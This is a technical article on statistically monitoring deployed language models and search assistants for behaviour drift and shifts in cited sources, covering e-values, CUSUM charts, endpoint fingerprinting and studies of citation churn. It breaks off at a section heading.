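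To find out how long an alert takes after the change, it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply factors. With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat. At a prevalence of 20%, each answer adds on average

0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.80/0.90) ≈ 0.044 nats

and evidence of 100 equals ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. The monitor therefore needs about 104 answers after the change, which takes five days at 20 answers a day and one day at 100. The wait varies a lot around this average, and roughly one change in ten would take more than 200 answers.

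| Chance of ever giving a false alarm | Evidence needed | Average answers after the change | Days at 20 a day | Days at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 67 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 100 | 104 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 156 | 7.8 | 1.6 |

Cutting the false alarm limit tenfold adds only about 52 answers to the delay. More frequent sampling shortens the delay but costs more. At the answer length and token price assumed earlier, 20 answers a day cost about $44 a year and 100 a day about $220, before any search fees. The difference is small for one question but about $88,000 a year for 500. A monitor with a five-day delay will usually miss a fault that lasts only three days, which is a problem for short-lived faults like Grok's, described later.

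### Stability Monitor

A monitor can accumulate evidence about whole answers in the same way. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which tracks commercial endpoints and publishes the results on a website, Stability Arena. Three of the paper's four authors work at Project VAIL, the organisation behind Stability Monitor.

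Every few hours, Stability Monitor sends an endpoint 800 requests of a few tokens each, drawn from a fixed set of prompts. It turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar lists. The 800 embeddings together are the endpoint's fingerprint. For each prompt, the monitor compares the new embeddings with those in the baseline fingerprint:

energy distance = 2 × average distance between the samples − average distance within sample 1 − average distance within sample 2

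This distance works like the one in Model Equality Testing and is also close to zero if nothing has changed, but it averages distances between embeddings instead of similarities between texts. Stability Monitor adds up the distances for all prompts and gets a p-value from a permutation test.

Stability Monitor then converts the p-values into e-values. A standard formula for this is e = 1/(2√p), which averages exactly 1 if nothing has changed and every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A p-value of 0.01 becomes 5, and one of 0.64 becomes about 0.6. Three independent fingerprints with p-values of 0.01 would give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, enough for an alert if the threshold is 100. When the accumulated evidence passes the threshold, it records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline. Leshin and colleagues don't say which formula or threshold they use.

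Every fingerprint is compared with the same baseline. If the baseline sample happened to be slightly unusual, all later p-values will tend to be low, and multiplying the e-values will count the same chance deviation repeatedly. Averaging the e-values is valid however they depend on each other, but the evidence then grows much more slowly.

In the controlled tests, the team took fingerprints of a local endpoint every hour and then tried five kinds of change to it: replacing a Qwen model with a Llama model, upgrading to a newer Qwen version, switching the serving software, quantising a 14-billion-parameter model from 16 bits to 8, and lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The monitor detected each of the first four at the next fingerprint and raised one alert for each. The temperature change took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect.

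Stability Monitor's result for 8-bit quantisation is impressive, since the rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues could not detect that change in two of three models. But the two studies tested different models, and Stability Monitor sends eight times as many requests. Detecting the temperature change took 18 fingerprints, which shows why it is useful to accumulate evidence across comparisons when no single one is convincing.

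In November 2025, Stability Monitor followed several companies' live endpoints for the open model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. The endpoint run by Moonshot, which developed the model, showed no changes, while nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra triggered an alert. In December, the monitor flagged a change at another host, Parasail, whose team confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

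Parasail's confirmation is valuable because outside monitors rarely get one, but it covers only one alert. DeepInfra may have changed its setup every few hours, or it may have spread requests over several kinds of machine, so that each fingerprint came from a different mixture of them. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of routing makes it hard to distinguish a change from an endpoint that is always somewhat unstable.

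Taking fingerprints often is affordable, though it costs far more than tracking log probabilities with a single "x". If each request used 20 input and 5 output tokens at $3 and $12 per million, a fingerprint would cost about 10 cents, and one every four hours about $210 a year. The method needs no log probabilities, and it can reuse the same prompts after the model changes, whereas border inputs may have to be found again. Like the one-token tests, it can't show a shop owner whether the model now recommends different software.

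### What the 104 answers assume

The vendor calculation depends on knowing how large the change will be. The next table shows the average wait at the 1% limit when the prevalence moves from 10% to various values.

| New prevalence | Answers if the monitor bets on 20% | Answers if it bets on the true new value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Usually no alert | 276 |
| 15% | 1,190 | 376 |
| 20% | 104 | 104 |
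| 40% | 22 | 15 |

A monitor that bets only on 20% works well for larger increases, but it is slow to detect an increase to 15% and useless for detecting a fall. It can instead split its stake equally among bets on all four values and add up the returns. The total evidence is then never less than a quarter of what the best bet alone would give, so splitting lowers the log evidence by at most ln 4 ≈ 1.4 nats. The wait to detect a change to 20% grows from 104 answers to at most 135, while the wait for 15% falls from 1,190 to at most about 490.

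The calculation also assumes that the old prevalence was exactly 10%. A baseline of 200 answers with 20 mentions has a standard error of about 2 points, so the true value could easily be 13%. The factors of 2 and 0.89 would then average slightly more than 1 even though nothing had changed, and the chance of ever giving a false alarm would rise from 1% to roughly 20%. A cautious monitor would test against the upper end of the plausible range, say 14%, but would then need about 340 answers to detect a rise to 20%. It is well worth paying about $12 for a baseline of 2,000 answers, which lowers the upper end to about 11.3% and the number of answers needed to about 145.

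Finally, the answers have to be independent, and shared search caches undermine this, as they do for the permutation test. If five requests get the same cached result, all five answers may name the vendor, and the monitor multiplies its evidence by 2⁵ = 32 for what is really one observation. Two such batches in a row would usually trigger an alert, so the monitor should count each batch as one observation. Real conversations are harder because each message depends on earlier ones. For these, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing for a change in how each observation depends on the past.

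### When the change comes late

The example so far assumes that the vendor's prevalence changed just as monitoring began. In practice, the monitor may run for months before anything changes, and the evidence for a change falls in the meantime. At an unchanged prevalence of 10%, it falls by about 0.037 nats per answer, or 22 nats after 30 days with 20 answers a day. If the prevalence then doubles, the monitor first has to make up that loss, so the alert takes about 600 answers, or another 30 days instead of five.

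The CUSUM chart, short for "cumulative sum", solves this problem. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and factories have long used such charts to detect faults in production. In terms of the vendor example, the rule is

evidence after answer n = factor for answer n × the larger of 1 and the evidence after answer n − 1

so old losses no longer count. When the vendor starts to appear more often, the evidence begins near 1 and grows at 0.044 nats per answer, whether the change comes in the first week or the fiftieth.

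But the chart will eventually give a false alarm even if the system never changes, because each new observation can trigger one. Its users therefore control the average run length, the average time to a false alarm. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves that an alert threshold of 100 guarantees an average run length of at least 100 observations, which at 20 answers a day is a guarantee of only five days.

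The guarantee is very conservative here. A rough calculation for the vendor example gives a real average of about 3,700 answers, or half a year, before a false alarm. Setting the threshold at 7,300, the number of answers in a year, could guarantee an average of one year without such a calculation, but the monitor would then need about 200 answers to detect the doubling.

Shin and colleagues also describe how to keep a lifetime limit on false alarms. The monitor starts a new bet at every possible date of change but gives each only a small part of the original stake. If it divides the stake equally among 1,000 days, each bet starts 6.9 nats behind, which delays the alert by about 156 answers. If the monitor runs indefinitely, later bets must start with ever smaller stakes, so the delay keeps growing, but only logarithmically with time.

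The better choice depends on what follows an alert. If an alert only triggers a second sample costing a few dollars, one false alarm a year is harmless and CUSUM's shorter delay matters more. A lifetime limit better suits an auditor who plans to publicly accuse a provider of changing a model.

### Watching 200 vendors at once

The same set of answers can be used to monitor every vendor it mentions, so watching 200 vendors takes no more requests than watching one. But 200 separate monitors, each with the 1% limit, could give up to two false alarms on average even if nothing had changed.

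With 200 vendors, the Bonferroni correction raises the evidence threshold for each one from 100 to 200 × 100 = 20,000, or from 4.6 to 9.9 nats. The average wait to detect a doubling from 10% to 20% grows from 104 answers to about 223, or about eleven days at 20 answers a day. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the threshold, it would grow to only about 275 answers with 2,000 vendors.

If several vendors change together, the monitor can detect them sooner by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. A method called e-Benjamini–Hochberg lowers the evidence threshold as more vendors accumulate evidence. With 200 vendors and a 1% limit, a vendor that changes alone still needs evidence of 20,000, but ten that change together need only 2,000 each, or about 171 answers. This suits drift monitoring because an update to the model or search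 index can move many vendors at once. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the method limits the expected share of false reports but not the chance of making one.

*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that these limits conflict with the average run length used for CUSUM. A chart with a finite average run length always raises an alert eventually, even if nothing has changed. In that case, a user who waits for the first alert before reporting will report only false changes, even if the chart took 10,000 observations to raise it.

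Dandapanthula and Ramdas divide the error by the expected monitoring time and call the result "error over patience". A team that accepts a false discovery rate of 10% and expects to watch for 100 days would set the limit at 0.1% per day. Their method doesn't require the vendors to be independent of one another, which is essential here because an assistant that names only three products has to drop one to add another. But the evidence for each vendor must stay valid even when the team looks at all the vendors to decide when to stop.

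Other procedures limit the false discovery rate by raising the threshold over time. The review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) warns that late changes then take much longer to detect.

### Changes too small to matter

With enough answers, a monitor will detect any lasting difference, even a vendor's rise from 10% to 10.5%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argued that a monitor should ignore harmless shifts while still allowing continuous checks. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models.

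Their test gives each prompt to the original model and the current one, and scores both answers from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained on earlier batches, turns these scores into numbers that tend to be higher for the original model. The test then multiplies its evidence by

factor = (1 + number for the old answer − number for the new answer) / e^ε

where ε is the tolerance. With numbers of 0.2 and −0.1, the factor is 1.30 without any tolerance and 1.24 with a tolerance of 0.05. If the two models differ by less than the tolerance, the evidence does not grow on average, and the chance of a false alarm stays below the chosen limit. The network may learn only from earlier batches, because a gambler who has already seen the result can always win.

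Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models and saved ten versions of each at different stages. With no tolerance and a 5% false alarm limit, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 samples. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5% over 4,000 samples. An ordinary test run repeatedly on the growing data gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models. That is only two runs out of 24, so Li's 75% is much stronger evidence against repeating an ordinary test.

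Choosing the tolerance is the hard part. In one test for changes in toxicity, the tolerance was 0.0038, the distance between Llama's answers under two sets of sampling settings. The test flagged all five versions of Llama trained on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics or turning code into text. This training had raised toxicity as a side effect.

For translation, the tolerance was the difference made by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the examples barely improved the translations, and the test needed about 100 samples to tell this model from Aya-23-8B, a clearly better translator. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the examples raised the average score on a standard translation measure from 0.079 to 0.121. The larger Aya model scored 0.123, and the test found no difference beyond the tolerance in ten runs of up to 600 samples. The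 test worked as intended, but a team that set its tolerance this way would get no alert if its translation score rose or fell by half.

A business can choose a tolerance more directly from the decision it has to make. If it would act only when a vendor's share of answers passes 15%, it can test whether the share is above 15% instead of whether it differs from 10%. The closer the new share is to that limit, the longer the alert takes. A business that sets a tolerance on an overall score can also miss a serious change that affects few prompts. Richter and colleagues say their test isn't designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which alter a model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. The test also allows only one tolerance for all behaviours, so a team that wants separate tolerances has to run separate tests with a Bonferroni correction.

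### Many judge labels and a few human ones

Finding out whether an answer contains a warning takes an AI judge, which makes mistakes, or a person, who is expensive. Prediction-powered monitoring combines the two:

estimate = judge's average on the many unchecked answers + average of (human label − judge's label) on the few checked answers

If the judge finds the advice to consult an accountant in 70% of 1,000 answers, and in another 100 answers the judge finds it in 68% and people find it in 83%, the estimate is 70 + (83 − 68) = 85%. People check new answers in every period, so the correction adapts if an update changes the wording of the advice and the judge starts to miss it. The earlier assumption of fixed error rates is no longer needed.

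*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that raises an alert when the lower confidence bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds the upper bound on the baseline rate plus a tolerance. Both bounds remain valid under repeated checks. In a test with a small question-answering model, each step had 15 answers labelled only by a judge and one with a true label. Harder questions began at step 200, and the error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alert at about step 500, compared with step 530 when it used only the true labels. Better judges led to earlier alerts, at step 509 with the weakest of five judges and step 450 with GPT-4.1.

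Saving 30 steps out of 250 is a modest gain. The team had also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a stricter monitor would take longer. The delay comes partly from tracking the average since deployment, in which a long good period hides a recent bad one.

*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for glide, a Python library that implements the method, simulates a team that wants an alert if its system's hallucination rate passes 30%. Each week, a judge labels 100 conversations for hallucinations and people check 20 of them. With a constant rate of 28%, a separate confidence interval for each week gave false alarms in 4 of 50 weeks, and the continuous monitor gave none. In a second run, the rate began to climb after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18, but the monitor did not raise an alert until week 38. By then the true rate was about 55%, though the average since launch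 was only about 36%. The tutorial used a 70% confidence level, which allows a 30% chance of a false alarm. A CUSUM chart, or an average over recent weeks with a suitable threshold, would probably have reacted much sooner.

Li's monitor deals with changes in the judge itself. Before monitoring begins, people label 200 fixed answers, called anchors. After every fifth new answer, the current judge scores one of the anchors again. The anchors never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed. In one test, the judge was switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. Li compared three ways of detecting this from the anchor scores, on a set of assistant answers and a set of summaries:

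| Method | False alarms, assistant answers | False alarms, summaries | Switch detected, assistant answers | Switch detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-values | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |
| Repeated test on a rolling window | 75% | 67% | 73% | 83% |
| Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |

The rolling test's detections mean little, because it also raised many alerts before the switch. Shin and colleagues note that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay when the distributions before and after the change are known exactly. Here the change was unknown and small, so Page–Hinkley's poor result doesn't show that CUSUM methods are inferior in general.

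The number of anchors matters as much as the method. Li also simulated a large drop in the judge's scores. With 50 anchors and a check after every twentieth answer, the monitor falsely signaled a decline in the product in 48 of 60 runs on the assistant answers, because the judge's lower scores triggered the product alarm before the anchors could show that the judge had changed. With 200 anchors and a check after every fifth answer, there were no such false alarms. This version cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every answer. A version that cost 21% as much missed most real declines in the product.

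### When to replace the baseline

After a real change, the monitor needs a new baseline, or it will keep reporting the same change. Suppose a business accepts an update that cuts a vendor's prevalence from 50% to 30%. If the monitor still compares answers with the old 50%, it will keep raising alerts, people will learn to ignore them, and a later fall to 15% may go unnoticed.

Replacing the baseline too readily is just as bad, because it can hide slow drift. If the vendor's prevalence starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a week, a monitor that compares each week with the last would need about 39,000 answers a week to detect the change with 80% power. After 20 weeks the prevalence is 30%, and a monitor could detect that drop with the same power by comparing 91 answers from the start of the period with 91 from the end. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and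 Risk Management* (2026) gives formulas for comparing current answers with either the previous period or the original baseline. A monitor can make both comparisons with the same answers, using the recent baseline to date sudden changes and the original one to detect slow drift.

Stability Monitor replaces its baseline only after an alert, which lets it detect most slow drift. But its new baseline is a single fingerprint taken just after the change, when the provider may still be moving users to the new version. If so, the completed rollout will look like a second change. Collecting the new baseline over several days is safer, but monitoring is weaker in the meantime. Each new baseline also starts a new series of bets, so a 1% limit on false alarms applies to each baseline separately. A monitor that replaces its baseline 20 times could have close to a 20% chance of at least one false alarm.

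Whoever replaces a baseline should first decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable. If the baseline reset automatically after every alert, the loss of a safety warning would become part of the baseline within hours. The old baseline and its raw answers should stay on file, because someone may later need to show what the system used to advise. Human labels can also go out of date, like the answer key for the election questions. Li therefore recommends relabelling the anchors periodically, but does not say how often.

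## Tracking cited sources: 17 weeks and 90 days of search answers

The websites a search assistant cites change from one answer to the next, even when the system is working normally. Anyone monitoring it needs to know how many sources come and go in an ordinary week before reporting a new or missing one.

SISTRIX's *AI Citation drift* measured this turnover for 82,619 prompts in six countries, using weekly snapshots from 17 December 2025 to 8 April 2026. It covered ChatGPT Search, Google's AI Mode (which answers in a chat) and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above ordinary search results). SISTRIX sells tracking of AI answers, so it gains if customers believe sources need watching.

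SISTRIX's main measure is churn-in, the fraction of domains cited this week that the service did not cite for the same prompt the week before. If an answer cites domains A, B, C and D one week and A, B and E the next, churn-in is 1/3. Churn-in counts only new domains, so if the second answer had cited just A and B, it would have been zero, although half the domains had gone. SISTRIX therefore also reports retention, the fraction of last week's domains that are still cited, which is 2/4 in both cases.

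| Service | Domains per answer | Weekly churn-in | Domains present in all 17 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | 11 | 5% | 8 on average |
| AI Mode | 14–16 | 56% (54–59% by country) | about 2 for the median prompt |
| ChatGPT Search | 3–4 | 74% in Germany, 60% in the UK, 42% in France | none for the median prompt |

The average for AI Overviews includes two very different groups of prompts. For 53% of prompts, no cited domain changed in 17 weeks, while for 19% the sources changed almost as fast as in AI Mode. SISTRIX checked whether it had repeatedly collected the same stored answer, and found that the text changed from week to week for 87% of the prompts with unchanged domains.

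In AI Mode, 86.5% of prompts have a stable core of one to five domains, and 89% of the other domains are new each week. These figures aren't quite consistent. With two core domains and thirteen others, 89% turnover among the others would give a churn-in of 77%, so many domains probably fall between permanent and short-lived. The test for permanence is also strict, since a site that appears in 95% of answers has only a 42% chance (0.95¹⁷) of appearing in all 17 weekly snapshots.

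In AI Mode, YouTube belonged to the core in 24% of cases, Wikipedia in 12% and news sites in 1.4%. It is therefore normal for a news site to drop out of an answer, but a monitor should pay more attention when an encyclopedia that had been cited for months drops out.

### How much of the churn is noise

SISTRIX collected about 19 snapshots per prompt over 17 weeks, so its weekly figures mostly compare one answer with one other answer. Two answers from the same afternoon would also differ, and SISTRIX did not measure by how much. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) measured this short-term variation in *Don't Measure Once*. They put 32 German-language prompts to four search assistants every day for about six weeks, and then up to ten times in quick succession. They measured overlap by dividing the number of sources two answers share by the total number of distinct sources across the two answers.

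The average overlap was 0.34 to 0.42 between answers from consecutive days, depending on the product area, and 0.32 to 0.43 between answers from the same 24 hours. Most of the day-to-day turnover is therefore random variation.

Their results can be converted into churn-in. For two equally long lists with overlap J,

churn-in = (1 − J) / (1 + J)

The same-day overlap was 0.318 for AI Mode and 0.233 for ChatGPT, or about 52% and 62% churn-in. SISTRIX's weekly figures are 56% for AI Mode and 42 to 74% for ChatGPT, depending on the country. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ and the overlaps were averaged before conversion, but turnover over a week seems only slightly higher than between two requests made a few minutes apart.

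The collection method can also make citations look more stable than they are. In the data behind *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), the snapshots of 4 and 5 June are exact duplicates, so the second day added no observations. SISTRIX's check of the wording makes such duplication unlikely for most AI Overviews. Still, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues) compared two runs of the same query and found AI Overviews less consistent than Google's ordinary results. That study compared pages, while SISTRIX compared domains, and a service can keep citing a website while switching between its pages. In SISTRIX's data, turnover is 74% for domains and 85% for pages.

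### Why BrightEdge found almost no change

BrightEdge, which also sells tracking, gives the opposite impression in *AI Search Citations*, reporting that 96.8% of cited domains showed no change in the week of 1 February 2026.

Part of the gap comes from what each company counts. SISTRIX compares the sources cited for each prompt separately, while BrightEdge looks at each domain's citations across thousands of prompts and five AI services. Suppose an assistant cites a review site for 30 of 100 prompts this week and for a different 30 next week. All 30 citations would be new by SISTRIX's method, but a pooled count would show no change. When SISTRIX later pooled 100,000 German ChatGPT answers a day in May 2026, the distribution of citations over domains normally moved by only 1 to 2% from one day to the next.

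Pooling can't explain the whole difference, though. A domain that appears for only one prompt has no other prompts to offset its changes, so at SISTRIX's rates it would often vanish within a week. But BrightEdge reports changes for only 0.4% of the less cited half of domains. BrightEdge may combine many answers per prompt before comparing weeks. The 96.8% figure also counts a tiny website the same as YouTube. Among the 50 most cited domains, 90% changed, and the domains that didn't change received only 43.5% of all citations.

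BrightEdge concludes that AI services are becoming more selective, because 87% of the changes were declines. Domains that account for 51% of citation volume declined, and domains that account for 5% grew. Shares of a total cannot nearly all fall at once, so the declines must be in the number of citations. The same pattern would appear if the company collected fewer answers that week.

### Ninety days of daily answers

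Daily answers over three months separate noise from slow drift better than weekly snapshots of single answers do. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about home internet in the US to three services every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026 and collected 143,249 answers. They used the services' APIs with small models, namely GPT-5.4 nano for ChatGPT, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and Perplexity's Sonar.

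To measure chance, they counted each page's citations separately on odd and even days. This is the same null test as splitting one run into odd- and even-numbered answers. The two counts had a correlation r of 0.82. A count over all 90 days is more reliable than a count over half of them, and a standard formula gives its reliability as

2r / (1 + r) = 1.64 / 1.82 ≈ 0.90

About 10% of the variation in how often the services cited different pages was therefore day-to-day chance. But the odd and even days both span June to September, so comparing them can hide changes over those months. If a service cites a page constantly in July and never in September, its odd-day and even-day counts are about equally high, and the page looks stable.

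Chen and Koudas therefore also divided the period into 14-day windows. They measured how much of the variation in citation counts between pages of the same website was common to two windows.

| Windows compared | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks apart | 40% | 47% | 22% |
| Ten weeks apart | 14% | 29% | 0% |

These figures describe how well the first window predicts which pages of a website a service will favour later, not how much two lists of pages overlap. Even within one window, only 63 to 67% of the variation was repeatable. After ten weeks, about a fifth of that repeatable pattern remained for ChatGPT and a little under half for Gemini. Perplexity's 0% is based on little data because 96% of its answers cited nothing.

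With slow drift on this scale, a baseline list of favoured pages from June would be nearly useless by September, but replacing it every week would hide the drift, as described earlier. A list of domains should stay useful for longer, although Chen and Koudas don't give the same calculation for domains.

Some of the change in cited sources comes from the web itself. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated its searches after about two months. Ordinary search results were the most stable of the systems it compared, yet even they overlapped by only 45% between the two rounds. The AI summaries covered much the same topics both times, though their sources changed.

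### Replaying the searches

When a source disappears, either the search step no longer finds it or the model no longer picks it from what the search returns. The finished answer looks the same in both cases. OpenAI's programming interface reveals the difference because it returns the search queries that the model wrote and the list of pages that came back. Chen and Koudas replayed their 651 questions 13 times, up to 7 October 2026. All 22,315 pages that ChatGPT cited were among the pages its searches had returned, so for any page

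prevalence = chance that the search returns it × chance that the model cites it once returned

The next table applies this to an invented review site that drops from 60% of answers to 30%.

| | Search returns the site | Model cites it when returned | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Search has changed | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Model's selection has changed | 80% | 37.5% | 30% |

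The monitor needs many replays to estimate these chances because ChatGPT writes new queries for every answer. Only 2.7% of the queries were the same between two runs on the same day.

A change in the first factor may still come from the model, since the model writes the queries. If it starts using more brand names in its queries, for example, or writes fewer queries per question, the likely cause is an update to the model or its instructions. If similar queries return different pages, the index or its ranking has probably changed.

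The second factor can be misleading as well. Chen and Koudas gave the model behind ChatGPT fixed sets of eight sources in different orders, without web search. It cited the same source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last. The Gemini model showed no such preference. If a site slips from first to eighth place in the search results, ChatGPT will cite it less often, even though it still chooses sources in the same way. A monitor can check for this by storing an old list of sources and giving it to the model again in the same order. If the model still cites the site as often as before, the change came from the search.

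The search step seems to matter most in these data. How often and how high a page appeared in the replays explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, compared with 2.8% for everything Chen and Koudas measured about the pages themselves. The replays were run after the 90 days and explained 42% of the variation in the last days but only 14% in the first two weeks, as expected if search results drifted and citations changed with them. Replays from the start would have been stronger evidence, so a monitor should log them along with its baseline.

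Replays test the programming interface, which can behave quite differently from the consumer product. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser, which also contain queries and retrieved pages. They asked 80 questions 20 times each. The pages that the programming interface retrieved in 20 runs, combined with five pages of Google results, included only 26 to 28% of the pages that the website cited and about half of the hostnames. Explaining a lost citation on the website therefore requires records from the website.

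Heavy sampling can change which model answers. In two of Jiang and colleagues' sessions, ChatGPT switched to a fallback model without notice after 14 and 16 answers. Anyone who counted sources without checking which model had replied would have recorded the switch as drift.

### Citation share, prevalence and their error bars

Marketing reports usually give a website's citation share, the percentage of all citations in a sample of answers that go to that site. This can differ from its prevalence, the percentage of answers that cite it at least once. If ten answers contain 50 citations and a site has five of them, its citation share is 10%. Its prevalence is 50% if the five are in different answers and 10% if they are all in one.

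Both are estimates from a sample, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) shows how uncertain such estimates can be. Sielinski, of the company IQRush, put 200 queries about running gear to OpenAI's SearchGPT. Tom's Guide had a citation share of about 9.5% and Runner's World about 6.0%.

Sielinski used the bootstrap to estimate how much such figures could vary by chance. This is the same random redrawing with repeats that Kaplan applied to questions, but here the computer has to redraw whole answers because citations within one answer depend on each other. After 1,000 rounds, the 95% interval for citation share ran from about 5.5% to 12.5% for Tom's Guide and from 4.0% to 8.0% for Runner's World. Sielinski concludes that we can't tell from this sample which site leads.

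The conclusion is right here, but checking whether intervals overlap is not a reliable test, since two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. Calculating an interval for the difference is better. The interval widths imply standard errors of about 1.8 and 1.0 points. If the two estimates are roughly independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a gap of 3.5 points is 1.7 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.09. Detecting a gap of this size with 80% power would take about 540 answers. When Sielinski repeated the 200 queries every ten minutes for four hours, Tom's Guide did have the most citations.

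An interval from one run can also be far too narrow. On the first of nine days, National Geographic had a citation share of 3.2% in Gemini's answers about bird feeders, with an interval from 2.4% to 4.2%. On the other eight days, its share was close to zero. The bootstrap assumes that the day's answers are typical, so the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the whole day was unusual.

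Sielinski's drift check uses the first day as a fixed baseline. It flags a website when a chi-squared test gives a p-value below 0.05 and the website's share has moved by more than a set minimum. The check could therefore have reported the loss of National Geographic every day, even though the first day was the unusual one. A baseline should draw on at least a week or two of separate days.

To get an interval five points wide on citation share, Sielinski needed 40 to 50 queries on Gemini in two of three topics, about 100 on Perplexity and at least 150 on SearchGPT. His follow-up, *From Stochastic to Stable* (Sielinski, 2026), proposes to stop collecting answers once the ranking of websites has settled and the differences between their shares exceed the uncertainty. That saves money, but the first paper found that SearchGPT's intervals could narrow and then widen again as more answers came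 in, so fixing the number of answers in advance is safer on that service.

### Alerts that don't go off every week

Suppose a monitor asks ChatGPT 100 questions once a week and reports every domain that was absent the week before. With 3.5 domains per answer and SISTRIX's churn-in of 74%, it would report

100 × 3.5 × 0.74 ≈ 260

Alerts for "new" domains would appear every week even when the system is behaving as usual, and people would soon stop reading them. The count is of pairs of a question and a domain, so a site that is new for ten questions counts ten times.

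One remedy is to wait until a new domain has appeared several weeks in a row. If every domain that ChatGPT draws on for a question has the same 26% chance of appearing in any week, then about 18 of the new domains (260 × 0.26²) will also appear in both of the next two weeks, and about one will appear in all of the next four. But five weeks is a long wait, and the rule misses important sources that don't appear every week. A site that has risen to 60% of answers has only a 13% chance of appearing in all four weeks after its first appearance.

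Collecting more answers each week works better than monitoring for more weeks. With 20 answers to each question, the monitor can define the core as the domains that appear in at least 14 of them, a threshold that Jiang and colleagues used for retrieved pages. To limit false alerts, it should report a domain only if it appeared in at most 6 of 20 answers in the baseline and appears in at least 14 now. Using the threshold of 14 alone would cause too many alerts, because a domain with a steady prevalence of 60% would reach 14 answers by chance about one week in four. Under the two-part rule, a domain with an unchanged prevalence of 50%, the worst case, has a 0.3% chance of meeting both conditions. A domain whose prevalence rises from 20% to 80% has an 83% chance. At the prices assumed earlier, the 2,000 answers cost about $12 a week before search fees.

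The loss of a core source is easier to detect, because a core source is rarely missing by chance. If each of the 100 questions has two core sources with a prevalence of 95%, about ten of the 200 will be missing by chance in any one week, but only one every two weeks will be missing twice in a row. Flagging core sources that are missing twice in a row suits AI Mode and AI Overviews, and it is the rule most likely to catch an operator who removes a source on purpose, as happened with Grok (described later). It is of little use for ChatGPT, where the median question has no core sources.

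The fourth rule tracks types of source, such as news, forums, shops and vendors' own pages, rather than individual websites. A shift towards vendors' own blogs matters a great deal to someone choosing accounting software, whichever blogs the assistant cites. Detecting a rise in vendors' pages from 20% to 30% of citations requires 290 citations per period by the usual formula, and 100 answers supply 350. Citations in the same answer are not independent, so two weeks of data would be safer.

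| Rule, for 100 questions | Answers per week | False alerts per week | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new domain | 100 | 260 | Hides real changes among false ones |
| New domain five weeks in a row | 100 | About 1 | Slow, misses sources that come and go |
| From at most 6 to at least 14 of 20 answers | 2,000 | At most about 0.3, with one 50% source per question | Misses rises to about 60% |
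| Core source missing two weeks in a row | 100 | 0.5 | Needs a stable core |
| Change in source type, tested weekly at the 5% level | 100 | 0.05 per type | Doesn't show which site changed |

The update of 23 May 2026 shows how useful it can be to track types of source. ChatGPT began to identify itself as GPT-5.5 that day, and SISTRIX's pooled measure jumped from its normal 1–2% to 47% within 48 hours. In German answers, citations of the newspapers *Welt* and *FAZ* about doubled, while the job site Indeed lost 47% and Tripadvisor 53%. The twenty biggest gainers together added only about one citation per answer, out of nearly 30, so most of the 47% must come from websites too small to list. SISTRIX notes that OpenAI may have changed the search step at the same time.

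A pooled count also catches losses that the core rule would miss. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that the tracking company Promptwatch saw Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fall from 3.83% to 0.52% in August 2026. Promptwatch could not rule out a fault in its own data collection. Its Reddit figures for two other services fell less, by 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode, which suggests that the cause is either a change in ChatGPT or a problem with how Promptwatch collects ChatGPT's answers. Reading a few dozen stored answers by hand would be the quickest way to find out which.

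### ChatGPT's citation swing of spring 2026

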